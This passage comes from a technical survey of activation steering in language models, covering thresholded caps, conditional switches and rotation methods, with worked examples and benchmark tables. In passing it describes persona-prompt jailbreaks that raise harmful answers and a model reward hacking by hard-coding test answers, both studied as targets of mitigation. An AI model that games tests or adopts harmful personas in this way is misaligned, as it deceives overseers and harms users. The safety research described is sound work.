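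Several studies from 2026 add or subtract decoder directions instead of clamping features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds them at a fixed strength, and only while the model is generating text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, subtracted the directions of three related features in Qwen3-1.7B. Subtracting any one of them left control tasks such as writing a recipe intact, but subtracting all three at the same strength produced sentences with placeholders in place of ingredients. A strict detector found such placeholders in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random directions distorted the activations by a similar amount. The damage therefore depended on which directions the edit used as well as on its size. This complicates concept removal, since Goodfire found that removing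 a concept often requires editing several features at once.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that common checks for broken text, which look for loops and odd lengths, detected no failures in some settings where word variety had fallen to a third of its normal level. Tests that relied on such checks may have missed some of the damage.

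## Edits that act only past a threshold

The conditional clamps at the end of the last section edited a token's activations only if some feature's value passed a threshold. Other steering methods also use thresholds to restrict the edit to the tokens or prompts that seem to need it, whereas a constant shift changes every token, including the many that needed no change.

### Caps and switches

A cap moves a projection back to a limit once it has crossed that limit. With r a direction of length 1 and τ an upper limit,

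T(h) = h − max(0, r·h − τ) r

A lower limit, or floor, works the same way from the other side:

T(h) = h + max(0, τ − r·h) r

A switch turns a whole edit on or off. It compares a score s(h) with a threshold θ, and in the simplest case it adds a vector:

T(h) = h + αv if s(h) > θ, and T(h) = h otherwise

An edit can also act when the score is below the threshold. Khoriaty and colleagues' conditional clamps were switches, as is the mask that turns on the rotation in adaptive angular steering, which the next section describes.

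The table compares a floor at 4 with a switch that adds 2r whenever the projection is below 4. Both use the sentiment direction r = (0.6, 0.8) from earlier sections.

| Projection before the edit | After the floor | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3.99 | 4 | 5.99 |
| 4.01 | 4.01 | 4.01 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 |

The floor changes nothing at the limit, and its change grows with the distance past it. The switch makes its full change as soon as the threshold is crossed, so activations at 3.99 and 4.01 end up almost 2 apart, and the one that was less cheerful becomes the more cheerful. Near the threshold, even a rounding difference can determine whether the edit happens.

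Neither edit passes the midpoint test. The activations (5, 5) and (5, 0) have projections of 7 and 3, and their midpoint, (5, 2.5), has a projection of 5. Both edits leave (5, 5) and the midpoint unchanged. The floor moves (5, 0) to (5.6, 0.8), so the two edited activations average (5.3, 2.9). The switch moves it to (6.2, 1.6), so they average (5.6, 3.3). If either edit were affine, this average would equal the edited midpoint, (5, 2.5).

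The floor does consist of two affine pieces. Above the limit it is the identity, and below the limit it is

T(h) = h − r(r·h) + τr

which is the edit that fixes a projection at a constant. The pieces agree where r·h = τ, so the floor is continuous. It moves each activation to the nearest point whose projection is at least τ. Applying it twice therefore changes nothing more, and it never moves two activations further apart. How well a single affine map can approximate these two pieces is a question for a later section.

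### Activation capping and the Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a floor to keep chat models in their usual character. These models are trained to answer as a helpful assistant, but some prompts and some long conversations lead them to answer as someone else. Lu and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and collected 1,200 responses for each. They took the model's average activation when it answered as itself and subtracted the average over the roles it had fully adopted. This difference of means is the Assistant Axis. Activations project higher onto it when the model answers as its default assistant than when it plays a role.

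They call their edit activation capping, although it sets a minimum:

T(h) = h − v·min(v·h − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis at one layer, and τ is the limit for that layer. When v is scaled to length 1, this formula is the floor above with the signs rearranged. At any other length, the correction would be wrong by a factor of the length squared.

To set the limits, Lu and colleagues computed projections for 912,000 responses in which a model either answered as itself or took on another identity. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best trade-off between reducing harmful responses and keeping the model's abilities. It was also close to the average projection of ordinary assistant responses.

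That second fact complicates the usual argument for capping. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, says the method acts only when activations leave their normal range, so most behaviour stays untouched. But if ordinary responses are spread evenly around their average, a floor near that average would change about half of them. Most of these changes would probably be small, because capping raises an activation just under the floor only as far as the floor. Capping at this limit therefore seems to change ordinary text slightly.

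Lu and colleagues also searched over which layers to cap, varying both the depth and the number of adjacent layers.

| | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 64 | 80 |
| Numbers of adjacent layers tried | 4, 8, 16 | 8, 16, 24 |
| Layers chosen | 46 to 53 | 56 to 71 |
| Limit chosen | 25th percentile | 25th percentile |

The main test used 1,100 prompts that each told the model to adopt a persona likely to comply and then asked a harmful question. Without the persona, the models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. With it, the three unedited models gave them 65.3% to 88.5% of the time. A language model judged the answers and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

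With the chosen settings, capping cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's summary gives roughly 50%. A 60% cut from those starting rates would still leave harmful answers to about 26% to 35% of the prompts.

To look for damage, Lu and colleagues ran four benchmarks with capping on at every token:

- IFEval, 541 problems on following instructions
- MMLU Pro, 1,400 questions on general knowledge
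- GSM8K, 1,000 arithmetic problems
- EQ-Bench, 171 problems on emotional intelligence, which they included because they suspected that capping might harm "soft skills"

They found no overall loss, and some settings raised a few of the scores slightly.

However, Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the limit using these same prompts and benchmarks, and the best of many settings on one set of tests will usually do somewhat worse on new ones. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) selected settings for additive steering on validation data and retested them on held-out data. The effects on behaviour carried over well, but when the permitted loss of capability was one percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings that steered at all still met the requirements for both behaviour and capability. With three points permitted, 72.7% did. If capping is similar, a small loss on new tasks would not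 be surprising. Such a loss would be hard to measure, because Lu and colleagues found that just switching to a faster software library lowered scores by 2% to 3%, as much as many of the effects one would want to detect.

The result also depends on the exact direction. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first principal component of the role vectors, the direction along which the roles vary most. Its cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis at the middle layer was above 0.71 in every model. Capping along it reduced harmful responses less than capping along the Assistant Axis did, in both Qwen and Llama.

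Besides testing single prompts, Lu and colleagues applied capping to a few long conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a simulated user kept insisting that Qwen was conscious, the projection fell over successive turns, and the model eventually endorsed the user's delusions. With capping, it hedged and suggested healthier steps. Both versions used the same user messages, so the simulated user never reacted to the capped model's replies, whereas a real user might have dropped the subject or pressed harder.

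### Capping one layer or several

Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get useful effects. One likely reason is that later layers can write along the axis after a correction. Suppose two neighbouring layers each have a floor of 5, and the stream arrives with a projection of 3. The first floor raises the projection to 5. If the next layer then writes −1.5 along the axis, the projection drops to 3.5, and the second floor is needed to bring it back to 5.

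Floors at several layers are harder to calibrate than a floor at one layer. Lu and colleagues calibrated their floors on responses generated without capping, but capping layer 46 changes the activations that layer 47 receives, so the value that was the 25th percentile at layer 47 may now be a different percentile. Belrose and colleagues avoided this problem with LEACE by fitting the layers in order.

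Each layer also has its own axis. If the axes at two layers have a cosine similarity of 0.9, adding 2 along the second also adds 1.8 along the first, even when the first projection was already above its limit. Floors along similar directions all move the activation the same way, so you can't tell the total change from any single limit.

Capping one layer was enough in a later study of reward hacking, in which a model passes a task's test without doing the task. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) capped Qwen3.5-27B's activations at layer 35 to reduce this behaviour. The study used 103 transcripts from coding problems with deliberately faulty tests, which a model could pass only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. Of these transcripts, 42 contained a successful hack.

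They derived a direction by contrasting reasoning in which the model decided to hack with reasoning in which it declined. Projections onto this direction were especially volatile shortly before a hack, which suggested that brief spikes might be a better warning than a high average. An upper cap suits that pattern because it trims the spikes and leaves the reasoning between them unchanged, whereas a constant shift would move all of it.

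Meek and colleagues also trained a direction with the cap applied, adjusting it to make the capped model more likely to continue honestly and less likely to continue with a hack. The cap leaves tokens below the limit unchanged, so a small adjustment to the direction has no effect on them, and they contribute nothing to training. Unlike a vector trained for addition, the direction has to pick out the right tokens as well as push them the right way.

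Meek and colleagues report significantly less reward hacking without a comparable loss of coherence or capability. Their model, behaviour and direction all differ from those in Lu and colleagues' work, so it isn't clear which difference made a single layer sufficient. Meek and colleagues also note that moving the limit to get a stronger effect makes the edit act on more tokens.

### An English limit in thirty other languages

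A limit is a fixed number chosen from one collection of text. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, checked whether the English limits for Qwen 3 32B would suit 30 other languages. For each language they computed the default state, which is the model's average activation when it answers questions without a role to play. They projected it onto the English Assistant Axis at layers 46 to 53, subtracted each layer's limit, and averaged the differences.

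English was the only language whose default state lay above its limit, so capping would leave English unchanged and raise the default states of the other thirty languages. The rise would be largest in languages with little text on the web, since a language's share of web pages and its default projection had a rank correlation of 0.831.

If nearly all activations in a language lie below the floor, capping no longer separates unusual responses from ordinary ones. It acts as the affine edit that sets the projection to a fixed value, here for nearly every token. An average below the floor doesn't prove that this happens, because individual tokens can still lie above it. The gaps were also measured in an uncapped model. In a capped model, the floor at the first capped layer would raise the activations that later layers receive, so the later corrections would probably be smaller.

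Yoo and colleagues measured projections and did not test how the capped model behaves in these languages. The extra push might be useful. When they used ordinary additive steering to push the model towards the assistant end in nine languages, the rate at which it gave clear help with harmful requests fell from 51.1% to 22.9%. With strong steering, the English axis and each language's own axis gave similar reductions. The effect of a permanent correction of this kind on ordinary conversations in Swahili or Tamil is unknown.

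Choosing a new limit for each language may not be enough, because the axis also differs between languages. The cosine similarity between a language's own axis and the English one ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two independent extractions agreed at 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili, so noise explains only a small part of the difference. Some of the rest could come from the machine translations Yoo and colleagues used, which no native speakers had checked.

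### Conditional activation steering

Capping uses the same direction to decide whether to act and to make the edit. Earlier, in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) used a condition vector c to detect a kind of prompt and a separate behaviour vector v to change the response. Their test case was refusal, which an ordinary steering vector induces on both harmless and harmful prompts.

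The test compares an activation with its own projection onto c:

s(h) = cos(h, p), with p = c(c·h)/(c·c)

Multiplying this out gives

s(h) = |c·h| / (|c| |h|)

The score is the absolute value of the cosine between h and c, so it doesn't depend on the length of h or the sign of the cosine. With c = (1, 0), the activations (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both score 0.6, although they point opposite ways along c. In practice, Lee and colleagues first passed p through a tanh function, which compresses large entries, but h and −h still get the same score.

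The edit adds αv when the score is on the chosen side of a threshold θ. It can check the score at one layer and add the vector at others. If the condition is met while the model is generating text, the edit keeps adding the vector at every later token. The change at a given token can therefore depend on earlier tokens, so it is not a function of the current activation alone.

Lee and colleagues built the condition vector in three steps:

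1. They generated 4,050 harmful prompts and matched each with an ordinary instruction from Alpaca, a general-purpose dataset.
2. For each prompt, they averaged the activations over all its tokens. They subtracted the overall mean and took the first principal component as c.
3. They searched over layers, thresholds and both directions of comparison for the combination with the highest F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of triggers that are correct, and recall, the share of target prompts that trigger the switch.

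For Hermes 2 Pro, one of the models, the search selected layer 7 and a switch that triggered when the score was *below* 0.048, which meant the activation was almost perpendicular to the "harmful" condition vector. The vector and threshold together define a region that contains most of the harmful prompts, and a high score does not necessarily mean that the concept is present.

They tested the switch on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new ordinary ones. The table shows refusal rates before and after for three of the models.

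| Model | Harmful prompts | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

These gains are large, and mistaken refusals rise only slightly. But the two kinds of prompt came from different datasets, so the switch could have responded to style as well as content. The test is also weak evidence of how the switch handles harmless questions on sensitive subjects, which are the most likely to trigger it by mistake.

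In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues matched the prompts more closely by rewriting the same 1,300 ordinary instructions to involve each of sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice. Rules for a single category worked, as did rules that joined two categories with "or". Reversing the comparison made a model answer prompts on one topic and refuse everything else, including topics absent from the training data. This restriction worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, which are closer in meaning to the other categories. Some rules interfered with one another. When one rule added refusals and another removed them, the first often became less effective.

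*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) later combined a cosine test with a cap. It measures the cosine between an activation and a direction for coherent English, and pulls the activation back towards that direction when the cosine falls below a floor. The floor lies midway between the tails of two cosine distributions, one from responses in which the model describes a concept in coherent English and one from responses in which it acts the concept out. A percentile of a single distribution is easier to compute, but it doesn't show how many unwanted responses lie on the safe side of the limit.

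### False triggers, misses and drift

Moving a threshold to catch more of the target usually causes more false triggers. The best balance depends on how common the target is. Lee and colleagues searched for thresholds on data in which half the prompts were harmful. Suppose instead that one prompt in a hundred is a target, and a switch triggers on 90% of target prompts and 2% of the others. Among 1,000 prompts, it triggers correctly on 9 and wrongly on about 20, so about two thirds of its interventions are mistakes.

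A mistake near the threshold does less harm with a cap than with a switch, because a cap barely moves an activation that falls just short of a floor, while a switch adds the whole vector. A cap does not have this advantage when the limit itself is badly placed, as it may be for languages other than English.

No threshold helps when the direction doesn't separate good cases from bad ones. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, models prompted to play an angel and a demon moved about equally far from the default assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers to later questions. A floor on the projection would therefore correct both roles or neither. Across all the roles, the correlation between the projection and the rate of harmful answers was moderate, from 0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value.

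Typical activations can also drift from the data used to set the limit. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed near the default assistant in coding conversations of up to 15 turns. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for much longer coding sessions, found substantial persona changes in some models over a session of 9,643 steps, and shortening the history did not reliably reverse them. Short conversations are therefore a poor guide to long ones. However, *ContextEcho* measured the models' replies rather than their projections, so it doesn't show that a cap would act more often in long sessions.

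An operator can track how often an edit acts over time. A rise in that rate could mean the model is drifting and needs the correction, or that ordinary text now falls past an outdated threshold. The projections are the same in both cases, so someone has to read the responses to tell which.

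## Steering by rotation at constant length

Adding a vector, ablating a direction and capping a projection all change an activation's length as well as its direction. Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, found that activations at the same layer have nearly the same length in three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They argued that an edit should therefore rotate an activation without changing its length. The argument assumes that direction, rather than length, carries the concept. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, largely confirmed this assumption in seven models, though they found that length still affects how stable steering is.

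### Adding a vector and restoring the length

The simplest way to keep the length is to add a steering vector v as usual and then rescale the result to the length that h had before:

T(h) = (h + v) · |h| / |h + v|

The scaling factor that restores the original length differs from one activation to the next, so no fixed matrix can do the rescaling. For example, let v = (0, −3). Adding it to (4, 3) gives (4, 0), which is scaled by 1.25 to (5, 0) to restore the length of 5. Adding it to (0, 5) gives (0, 2), which is scaled by 2.5 to (0, 5). The midpoint of the two original activations is (2, 4). Adding v gives (2, 1), which is scaled by 2 to (4, 2). An affine edit would have sent the midpoint to the average of the two results, (2.5, 2.5), so this edit is not affine.

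On the residual stream, the rescaling doesn't change the input to the next reading matrix, but it does change how much later layers' outputs contribute relative to what is already in the stream.

Rescaled addition turns h within the plane that contains h and v, and a larger v turns it further. Because the total length is fixed, increasing v's share also shrinks the rest of the activation. *GGSS* (2026), a study of reducing bias in models that read both images and text, compared rescaled addition with a rotation along the sphere. At one ordinary setting, rescaled addition had the lower bias score, 1.51 against 2.41, but the difference was well within noise. At a strength of 1.0, rescaled addition produced 72 unparseable answers out of 80, while the rotation did not fail this way in any run.

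### Choosing a plane

Vu and Nguyen's method, Angular Steering, fixes a plane in advance and then turns every activation within it. Their main test case was refusal, and they also steered emotions. They find the plane in four steps:

1. Run two contrasting sets of prompts through the model and record the last prompt token's activation after each norm, which gives two recordings per block.
2. At each recording point, subtract one class mean from the other. This gives one candidate direction per point.
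3. Take the candidate with the highest average cosine similarity to the others and scale it to length 1. This is b₁.
4. Find the first principal component of all the candidates, remove its component along b₁, and scale what remains to length 1. This is b₂.

Suppose b₁ = (1, 0, 0) tracks sentiment and the principal component is (0.8, 0.6, 0). Removing 0.8b₁ leaves (0, 0.6, 0), which normalizes to b₂ = (0, 1, 0).

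The second axis captures how the direction shifts from layer to layer. Vu and Nguyen rejected the plane through h and the concept direction because it changes with every activation, takes more computation and may contain unrelated features. They acknowledge that their own choice is a heuristic, but a plane spanned by two random directions had little or no effect on the target behaviour in five of six models.

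They apply the rotation to the normalised copy that each attention and MLP layer reads. Keeping the length fixed there doesn't guarantee an input that RMSNorm could have produced, because RMSNorm's outputs all lie on one ellipsoid and a rotation can move a vector off it. With gains of 1 and 2, for example, RMSNorm sends (1, 1) to (1, 2). A quarter turn takes that to (−2, 1), which has the same length but is off the ellipsoid.

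### Offset angles and target angles

Once the plane is chosen, there are two ways to rotate activations within it. The first, a fixed-offset rotation, turns every activation by the same angle φ. Its matrix is the matrix Q from the earlier section on folding, with b₁ and b₂ in place of u and v, and an engineer can fold it into the weights.

A target-angle rotation brings every activation to the same angle θ, measured from b₁ towards b₂. Let P = b₁b₁ᵀ + b₂b₂ᵀ, so that Ph is the part of h in the plane. Then

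T(h) = h − Ph + |Ph| (cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

The first two terms ablate both directions. The last term adds a vector of the same length as the part removed, at the chosen angle. The vector in brackets is the same for every activation, so the software can compute it once.

Suppose h = (3, 4, 12), which has length 13. Its part in the plane of the first two entries is (3, 4, 0), with length 5 and an angle of about 53 degrees. An offset of 90 degrees moves the angle to about 143 degrees and gives (−4, 3, 12). A target of 90 degrees gives (0, 5, 12). Both results still have length 13, and neither edit changes the third entry.

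The midpoint test separates the two forms:

| | Before the edit | Offset of 90° | Target of 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| First activation | (3, 4, 12) | (−4, 3, 12) | (0, 5, 12) |
| Second activation | (4, −3, 12) | (3, 4, 12) | (0, 5, 12) |
| Average of the two results | | (−0.5, 3.5, 12) | (0, 5, 12) |
| Midpoint of the two activations | (3.5, 0.5, 12) | (−0.5, 3.5, 12) | (0, 3.54, 12) |

The offset form passes because it is linear. The target form fails because it depends on |Ph|, which involves a square root and is the only part of the edit that isn't affine.

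The two activations started 90 degrees apart in the plane, and the target form sent both to the same point. It keeps the length of each activation's part in the plane but erases the original angle, so later layers can't recover from the edited activation whether the text was cheerful or gloomy. The offset form is reversible, since turning back by 90 degrees restores both activations, but it gives less control over where they end up. For example, an offset of 180 degrees makes cheerful activations gloomy and gloomy ones cheerful.

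An offset of zero changes nothing, but a target of zero moves every activation's part in the plane onto b₁. No target setting leaves all activations unchanged.

### The adaptive mask

Adaptive Angular Steering applies the target form only to activations with a positive projection onto b₁:

T(h) = h + m · (|Ph| (cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂) − Ph), with m = 1 if b₁·h > 0 and m = 0 otherwise

The mask turns the rotation on or off, which adds a discontinuity to the edit. With a target of 180 degrees, (0.01, 5, 12) moves to about (−5, 0, 12), while (−0.01, 5, 12) stays where it is. The two activations start 0.02 apart and end about 7 apart. The mask also limits which texts the edit can change. If b₁ points towards cheerfulness, gloomy activations with a negative projection onto b₁ never change, so an operator who wants to make gloomy text more cheerful has to reverse b₁.

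Vu and Nguyen tested targets at every 10 degrees around the circle. Without the mask, their models with 7 to 14 billion parameters wrote coherent text at every angle, but two 3B models often produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles. Although the prompts were in English, Llama-3.2-3B mixed in phrases from various languages and Qwen2.5-3B mainly Chinese. For the Qwen model, perplexity, which here measures how improbable the text is under the unsteered model, was well above its unsteered level on more than half the circle. Adding the mask made perplexity lower and steadier. Vu and Nguyen suggest that smaller models pack more features into the same plane, so steering one disturbs others. Erasing the angle may also contribute, since steering without the mask does this to every token before every layer.

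On six general benchmarks of 100 questions each, the masked version kept accuracy close to the unsteered level, except in Qwen2.5-3B, which lost accuracy at angles between 160 and 280 degrees. The masked version slowed generation by 0.2% to 3.8%.

To steer emotions, Vu and Nguyen built one plane for happiness and sadness and another for anger and calmness, and used a separate model to rate the steered answers. The happiness score was low at 0 degrees, rose steadily until 140, and fell back between 290 and 310. When asked how it felt, the steered model generated descriptions of numbness at 0 degrees, peaceful contentment at 100 and exuberant joy at 230. The anger score was high up to 50 degrees and lowest between 120 and 180. Behaviour changed gradually with the angle on both planes, but the useful angles differed between them, so an operator has to find them by testing.

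### Are addition and ablation special cases?

Vu and Nguyen present Angular Steering as a generalisation of additive steering and directional ablation. Their proof notes that addition and ablation change only the component of h along a unit direction d, so the result stays in the plane of h and d. Rescaling the result to the original length of h therefore gives a rotation of h in that plane. Ablation always leaves the result at 90 degrees to d, while addition turns h by less than 180 degrees.

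The algebra is right, but the plane of rotation changes with h, whereas Angular Steering uses a fixed plane. Ablating b₁ from (3, 4, 12) gives (0, 4, 12), or (0, 4.11, 12.33) after rescaling to length 13. No rotation in the plane of b₁ and b₂ can produce the rescaled vector, because such a rotation leaves the third entry at 12. The target form at 90 degrees gives (0, 5, 12).

If the plane can change with h, being a rotation is a very weak property. For any edit T with a nonzero result, a rotation in the plane through h and T(h) takes h to the direction of T(h). When the edit adds a fixed vector, both the plane and the angle vary with h, so the edit corresponds to neither a fixed offset nor a fixed target.

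The proof also doesn't account for changes in length. Vu and Nguyen say the equivalence is exact only when lengths are fixed, and approximate in practice because RMSNorm stabilises them. This argument holds for the input to the next reading matrix when the edit comes before the norm. It fails for the residual stream itself, because ablation shortens the activation, which gives later layers' outputs more weight. It also fails for edits made after the norm, where Vu and Nguyen apply theirs.

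The difference between the planes has practical consequences. In the plane of h and d, all of h lies in the plane, so the target form becomes

T(h) = |h| (cos θ d + sin θ h⊥/|h⊥|)

At a target angle of 0 degrees, the rotated activation is |h|d, which retains no information about the text except its length |h|. At 90 degrees, it is the ablated activation rescaled to its original length, so only one direction is removed. Vu and Nguyen compared the two planes using the adaptive version. The table gives perplexity over all target angles, with the highest value in brackets.

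| Model | Unsteered | Fixed plane: mean (highest) | Plane of h and d: mean (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.6 | 2.9 (4.0) | 5.6 (56.7) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6 | 2.1 (2.7) | 4.8 (33.5) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.2 | 3.2 (6.0) | 3.6 (13.0) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0 | 8.8 (17.2) | 3.7 (33.7) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 9.4 (15.7) | 15.3 (62.2) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.2 | 2.2 (2.3) | 8.3 (35.1) |

The highest values are much worse in the changing plane for every model. A low mean is harder to interpret, because repetitive text is also predictable. In the changing plane, benchmark accuracy fell sharply except near 90 degrees. Vu and Nguyen attribute this drop to interference from unrelated features, but the formula explains it more directly. As the angle moves away from 90 degrees, d makes up more of the activation, and near 0 or 180 degrees almost nothing else remains.

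### Householder pseudo-rotation

Pham and Nguyen's earlier method works in a changing plane too, but limits the damage with a trained gate and a trained angle. It starts from a reflection. They train a linear probe to tell truthful from untruthful activations, with no constant term, so that its boundary passes through the origin. With r a unit vector along the probe's weights, pointing to the truthful side, the reflection across the boundary is

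Hh = h − 2r(r·h)

This is partial ablation with λ = 2. It is linear and preserves length. An engineer could fold it into the weights, like a rotation, if it were used on its own.

The full edit adds two things that are not linear. The gate reflects only those activations that the probe places on the untruthful side. With r = (1, 0), it sends (−3, 4) to (3, 4) and leaves (3, 4) alone. Reflection and gate together give

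T(h) = h + 2 max(0, −r·h) r

which makes exactly twice the correction of a floor at zero, and is continuous for the same reason. Then a small neural network with four layers reads h and predicts how far to turn it. Let γ₂ be the angle between h and its reflection, and γ₁ the predicted angle. The edited activation is

T(h) = [sin γ₁ · Hh + sin(γ₂ − γ₁) · h] / sin γ₂

This rotates h by the predicted angle γ₁ in the plane containing h and its reflection, without changing the length of h. For h = (−3, 4) and a predicted angle of 90 degrees, the result is (4, 3). The reflection now only sets the plane and direction of the rotation. The predicted angle need not approach zero as an activation approaches the boundary, so the full edit can be discontinuous there.

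Pham and Nguyen trained on 45% of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, tested on 50%, and edited the five layers where the probe was most accurate. The table gives the multiple-choice score MC1, with standard errors of about 2.4 points. ITI is Inference-Time Intervention, the additive truthfulness method mentioned earlier.

| Edit | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
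| None | 29.6% | 36.4% | 54.3% |
| ITI | 33.7% | 39.9% | not tested |
| Gate and reflection only | 30.1% | 35.9% | 53.8% |
| Full method | 51.8% | 52.3% | 55.0% |

The reflection alone produces no gain, so the large gains on the two Llama models depend on the predicted angle. On Mistral, the gain is smaller than the standard error.

The gains were also much smaller when the models wrote their own answers than on multiple-choice questions. The share of answers worded more like the true references than the false ones rose from 38.4% to 42.3% in Llama 2 and from 43.3% to 44.7% in Llama 3. Multiple-choice scoring may explain the difference, because it runs each candidate answer through the model and compares the answers' probabilities. The gate was trained on the tokens of true and false answers, so it should act mostly on the false ones. A large rotation could then make a false answer less probable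 simply by disturbing the model's activations on it.

Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 13.71 to 13.72 in Llama 2 and from 11.95 to 11.96 in Llama 3. Under ITI at its recommended strength, it was 14.20 and 17.05, respectively. The small change suggests that the edit did almost nothing on ordinary text, either because the gate stayed closed or because the predicted angles were tiny.

Pham and Nguyen also report gains on three other multiple-choice tests. The largest was on a set of simple ethical questions, where Llama 2's score rose from 21.7% to 60.9%. All the scores on this set are multiples of 1/23, so it probably contains 23 questions, and the gain would be nine more correct answers.

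### Spherical Steering

*Spherical Steering* (2026), by You and colleagues, moves each activation part of the way towards a target direction instead of using a trained angle. The method divides h by its length to get x, a point on the unit sphere, and scales the difference of class means to length 1 to get the target μ. It then moves x towards μ and away from −μ along the geodesic, the shortest path on the sphere, and restores the original length.

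*Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) identifies the path as spherical linear interpolation. In its standard form, with ω the angle between x and μ, and t the fraction of the path to cover,

T(h) = |h| · [sin((1 − t)ω) x + sin(tω) μ] / sin ω

With μ = (1, 0) and t = ½, the activation (−3, 4) starts 127 degrees from μ, turns by about 63 degrees, and ends at (2.24, 4.47). With t = 1 it would end at (5, 0), and so would every other activation of length 5, so t has to stay well below 1 for the activation to keep any other content. The formula is also undefined for an activation that points exactly along −μ, since the paths from there to μ are equally short in all directions. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), which presents a related method, excludes that case by definition.

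Even with t fixed, the edit is not affine, because an affine map would send the midpoint of two inputs to the midpoint of their outputs. Halving the angle to μ sends (3, 4) to (4.47, 2.24) and (3, −4) to (4.47, −2.24), so the midpoint of the outputs is (4.47, 0). The midpoint of the inputs, (3, 0), already points along μ, so the edit leaves it unchanged.

In practice the strength is not fixed. *Spherical Steering* adds a confidence gate, which adjusts the strength to the activation. As *Steering Geometry* (2026) describes it, the gate compares how well x fits each of the two poles, μ and −μ, and the rotation acts when the contrary pole is sufficiently favoured. The comparison borrows from the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the bell curve for points on a sphere, whose density is proportional to exp(κ μ·x). If both poles are equally common, the probability that x belongs to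 the contrary one is

1 / (1 + exp(2κ μ·x))

The constant κ sets how sharply the probability changes. If κ is 20, the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.12 as the cosine with μ rises from −0.05 to 0.05, a change of about 6 degrees in the angle.

Paper Notes' *Spherical Steering*, a third-party summary, reports gains of about 10% in multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA and two tests of everyday reasoning, COPA and StoryCloze. These gains raise the same doubt as Pham and Nguyen's, because the gate responds to the answer's own tokens.

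The later paper *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tried to match rotation with additive steering by the size of their side effects on neutral text, but the gate made this difficult. For sentiment, the gate stayed mostly closed in a Llama and a Qwen model, and in Qwen no direction produced side effects as large as those of the additive benchmark. With some directions, the gate also opened more on the test sentences than on neutral ones, so matching the side effects did not ensure equal steering. The study didn't run the rotation without its gate, so its results can't show what the rotation alone would do.

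### Zero as the dividing line

A gate may rarely open because of where the boundary between the classes is placed. The adaptive mask, Pham and Nguyen's probe and the two poles of Spherical Steering all put it at a projection of zero, a natural choice because rotation turns activations around the origin. In the running example, however, the average projection is positive for both classes, 5 for gloomy texts and 9 for cheerful ones. The adaptive mask would therefore edit nearly all of them, and a gate that opens only for activations near −μ would edit almost none. Subtracting the mean first would put zero between the classes, but a rotation around the mean no longer preserves the activation's length.

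Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, check each layer for this problem. They project both class means onto one global direction and steer only at layers where the two projections have opposite signs. In the models they examined, the classes overlapped near zero in early layers and moved to opposite sides of zero in the middle layers. They criticize earlier rotation methods for editing every layer alike, including early layers where the concept has not yet emerged.

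Angular Steering's target form does preserve length, contrary to their other objection. They set θ = 0, show that the edited activation generally differs from h, and conclude that its length differs too. But different vectors can have the same length, as when the target form with θ = 0 sends (3, 4) to (5, 0). The edit doesn't change the part of h outside the plane or the length of the part inside it, so by Pythagoras the length of h doesn't change either.

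Dang and Ngo replace the target form with the fixed-offset matrix. The actual effect is that activations keep their original angles relative to one another, though Dang and Ngo describe the change as restoring the length.

They tested eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average accuracy of seven of them on five benchmarks of 100 questions each. The results for each method are at the angle that most changed the target behaviour, which was again refusal.

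| Model | Unsteered | Angular, no mask | Angular, adaptive | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.6% | 8.2% | 35.6% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 26.8% | 61.6% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.8% | 50.0% | 67.2% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 59.2% | 14.0% | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.4% | 0.2% | 59.8% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2% | 62.6% | 68.4% | 73.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57.6% | 0.2% | 20.0% | 58.0% |

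Selective Steering stays within two points of the unsteered model everywhere. Its advantage over the adaptive version is large in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B and small or absent in the three Llama models.

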